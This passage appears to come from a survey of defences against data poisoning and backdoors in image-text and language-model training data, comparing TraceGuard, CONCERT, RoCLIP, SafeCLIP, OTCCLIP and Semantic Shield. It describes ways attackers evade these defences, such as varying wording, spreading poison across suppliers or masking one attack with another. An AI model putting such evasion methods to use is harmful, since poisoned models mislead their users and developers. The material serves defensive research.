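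Evading TraceGuard evidently doesn't always weaken an attack. When the Text-Guided Backdoor used more varied wording, TraceGuard's recall fell from 100% to 13%, but the unfiltered attack was no weaker on average. Its success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%. The exact figures are uncertain because results varied widely between training runs.

One attack can also cause TraceGuard to miss another in the same dataset, because TraceGuard removes only one set of samples. With four attacks present, it found at least 90% of the poison from three of them but almost none from BadCLIP++. With only BadCLIP++ and the patch backdoor present, it found all the poison from BadCLIP++ but missed 95% of the poison from the patch backdoor.

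On datasets with no poison, TraceGuard discarded 5% to 10% of the samples when they came from a single source and 20% when they came from a mixture of four. It always removes some samples, so it can't identify a dataset as clean. In the mixture, it removed 41% of the CC3M samples but only 6% of those from the COCO validation set. Like filtering by CLIP score, it can therefore change what kinds of images a model learns from.

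### Auditing suppliers and combining two selectors

Ren and colleagues propose CONCERT as a defence against poisoned samples fitted to a selector. It checks whether the selector chooses one supplier's data suspiciously often, then requires a second selector to agree with the first. It does not try to recognise the poisoned samples themselves.

Suppose a selector keeps 1,500 records from a pool of 10,000, and one supplier provided 100 of the records in the pool. If that supplier's records were no better or worse than average, about 15 of them would be selected. The audit uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, to calculate the chance of any higher count. The chance of 40 or more is far below one in a million, so the audit would flag a supplier with that many records selected. It also corrects for the number of suppliers, since among thousands of honest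 ones a few will do unusually well by luck.

The audit would also flag a supplier with excellent data, so a flag is a reason to inspect the data, not proof of an attack. The audit is also weaker when an attacker spreads the poison over several suppliers. With the poison spread over six suppliers, it detected the attack in 28.5% of tests with false facts and 17.3% of tests with insecure code, using the stricter of two corrections.

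The agreement check ranks every record with both selectors, from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst, and uses the poorer rank:

$$g(i)=\max\{r_a(i),\,r_b(i)\}$$

CONCERT keeps the records with the lowest g, which is the larger of the ranks given by its two selectors. A record ranked 0.01 by one selector and 0.60 by the other has a g of 0.60, so it comes behind a record that both rank 0.20. For the second selector, CONCERT uses the available one whose ranking correlates least with the first selector's.

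In tests with a 32-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the enrichment factor of false facts from 3.59 to 0.67 and that of insecure code from 6.67 to 0. The damage from false facts fell by 75%, and the model wrote insecure code in none of 90 tests, compared with 56 before. CONCERT kept 96% and 90% of the first selector's best clean records in the two tests, whereas switching to the second selector alone kept 51% and 60%.

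The second selectors in these tests were already resistant to the poison when used alone. IFD selected none of the insecure code, and AlpaGasus, a selector that rates quality, diluted the false facts. Two selectors can both favour the same poison even if their scores correlate weakly across the whole pool, and combining them would then offer much less protection. Ren and colleagues found that adding an arbitrary second selector doesn't make the result safe.

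CONCERT held up against an attacker who knew both selectors and submitted the records that did best under the combined rule. It still selected no insecure code, and the enrichment of false facts rose only from 0.44 to 0.56. But this attacker could only choose among records written in advance, and an attacker who writes new records to suit both selectors has not been tested.

### What a version for image-text data would need

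Ren and colleagues tested only text. For web images, the natural equivalent of a supplier is the hosting domain, which can be read from the links in a dataset. But there are millions of domains, many with only a few images. If a filter keeps 30% of the pairs, the probability that all 13 pairs from an average domain pass is 0.3¹³, or about 1 in 6 million. With a million domains, the strict correction requires a probability below 1 in 20 million, so the audit could never flag a domain with 13 pairs or fewer. It would have to group domains, for example by owner, and someone who buys expired domains could make that hard.

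An audit would also need to compare each website with similar ones. Hong and colleagues found that stock-photo sites pass the CLIP filter far more often than other sites, so a simple audit would mostly flag those.

The second selector would have to measure something other than how well a caption fits its picture. Another CLIP model is a poor choice, because pictures altered to fool one often fool others, and accurate captions score well with all of them. A measure based on relationships between samples, like those in TraceGuard, seems more promising. The low-correlation rule would also need a safeguard, because a selector that ranks pairs at random would satisfy it.

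### Training that tolerates poison

Some defences weaken the link between a poisoned image and its caption during training, rather than removing samples beforehand. RoCLIP matches each image with the most similar caption from a random pool, which may separate a poisoned image from the caption the attacker chose. SafeCLIP matches images with captions only in pairs it classifies as safe. For the remaining pairs, it compares images only with images and captions only with captions.

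Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, argue that one vector for a whole image can hide a small inconsistency. Their method, OTCCLIP, also gives images new captions, but compares patches of the image with tokens (words or parts of words) in the caption. If $s_{uv}$ is the similarity of patch u and token v, it looks for the cheapest way to match them all:

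$$\min_{T}\sum_{u,v}T_{uv}\,(1-s_{uv})$$

Here $T_{uv}$ is the amount of patch u assigned to token v, and the total for each patch and token is fixed. The fixed totals stop a caption from winning on one good word alone. Each image gets the caption with the lowest total cost, and extra training losses then align the parts of the new pair. (The actual calculation adds a term that makes it faster.)

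*Semantic Shield* (Ishmam and Thomas) uses a language model to list things that should be visible given the caption, such as sails and water for a boat. During training, the method links image patches to the items on the list, discourages the model from attending to patches that match none of them, and gives less weight to pairs that match poorly overall. A trigger patch might cover a paw in one picture and grass in another, so it has no consistent match. A trigger made of faint texture across the whole picture could be harder to isolate, because it would also cover the patches that do match.

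Zhang and colleagues report that OTCCLIP reduced attack success to 0% in most cases and gave better accuracy than earlier defences. Ishmam and Thomas report that their defence protected the model much better than earlier methods did while keeping it useful.

Independent tests of three of these methods are less favourable. In this table from Li and colleagues' comparison, each cell gives the change in attack success, followed by the change in performance on ordinary inputs, both in percentage points. A good defence has a large negative first number and a second number near zero or above:

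| Attack | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | Semantic Shield | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch backdoor | −15.4 / −14.9 | +75.0 / −51.4 | −7.7 / +3.6 | −37.5 / +3.8 |
| Targeted poisoning | 0.0 / −13.0 | −12.5 / −76.8 | 0.0 / +2.2 | −100.0 / +1.1 |
| MM-Poison | −20.8 / −59.0 | −19.8 / −74.5 | +24.6 / +0.3 | −19.8 / −0.5 |
| BadCLIP | 0.0 / +25.5 | −0.1 / −2.6 | −19.0 / −23.5 | −69.7 / +0.3 |
| ToxicTextCLIP | −92.9 / −17.8 | −4.6 / −55.4 | +1.4 / −6.8 | +0.9 / −1.2 |
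| BadCLIP++ | −85.4 / −5.2 | −64.4 / −25.2 | −27.0 / −23.6 | −88.2 / −2.4 |

RoCLIP was the only defence in the comparison that came close to stopping ToxicTextCLIP, but it lowered performance on ordinary inputs by 17.8 points. Replacing captions, as RoCLIP does, can also separate the images and captions in the few dozen poisoned pairs that the filters missed.

Huang and colleagues did not find the large losses in accuracy reported for SafeCLIP in 2026. In their tests on 2.3 million pairs, SafeCLIP models reached 16.5% to 17.6% on ImageNet, about the same as ordinary CLIP models, while RoCLIP models reached 12.2% to 15.2%. Dataset size may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues note that with 0.5% poison, SafeCLIP classes over 70% of the clean pairs as risky. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, that would leave fewer than 30,000 for learning to match images with captions. The losses on a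 web-scale dataset may therefore be much smaller than those reported in 2026.

The two sets of tests also gave different results for the patch backdoor. SafeCLIP and RoCLIP both stopped it in Huang and colleagues' tests, but in the 2026 comparison RoCLIP reduced its success rate by only 15 points and SafeCLIP raised it by 75. In both sets, the defences gave little or no protection against targeted poisoning, which still succeeded every time in Huang and colleagues' tests. RoCLIP reduced the success rate of clean-label poison from 95% to 0%. Its new captions alone might not explain this, since a new caption for a dog is still about a dog, but RoCLIP also alters the images during training, which may have disrupted the trigger.

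Filtering and tolerant training can work together. Huang and colleagues removed the most suspicious 10% of pairs, then added a training objective that compares images with similar images and captions with similar captions. With both in place, no attack succeeded more than 0.3% of the time, and ImageNet accuracy was slightly higher than with ordinary training on the poisoned data.

### Requirements, costs and informed attackers

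| Defence | What it needs | Main cost | What an informed attacker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local density | A model trained on the suspect data | About 100 GPU-hours of training for CC3M | Untested for someone who controls only the data |
| TraceGuard | A public encoder and the whole dataset | 3 to 4 hours for 590,000 pairs, plus lost clean data | Make the shared pattern less visible, sometimes at the cost of a weaker attack |
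| CONCERT | Reliable supplier records and a second selector | Another scoring pass | Spread data over many suppliers, or suit both selectors |
| Tolerant training | Control over the training method | Accuracy, in some tests | Use poison that the new matching rule still accepts |

Huang and colleagues tested an informed attacker who also controlled the training, and the detector worked even better. Someone who can only publish data has different options, so little can be inferred from this result about a realistic attack.

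CONCERT's second score can take more compute than the first. For a pool of 5,500 records, it took 0.97 GPU-hours, compared with 0.07 for the original selector. At that rate, scoring billions of image-text pairs would be impractical, although a small image-text model could need far less compute.

If TraceGuard's running time grew in proportion to the dataset, DataComp's smallest pool of 12.8 million pairs would take about three days on the same hardware, and the largest would take a thousand times as long. Running TraceGuard only on the top 30% of pairs by CLIP score would save most of that time. But this filtering would also change each sample's neighbours and the share of poisoned samples, and TraceGuard is sensitive to both. The published tests don't cover that combination, so a dataset builder would have to test it on data with known poisoned samples first.
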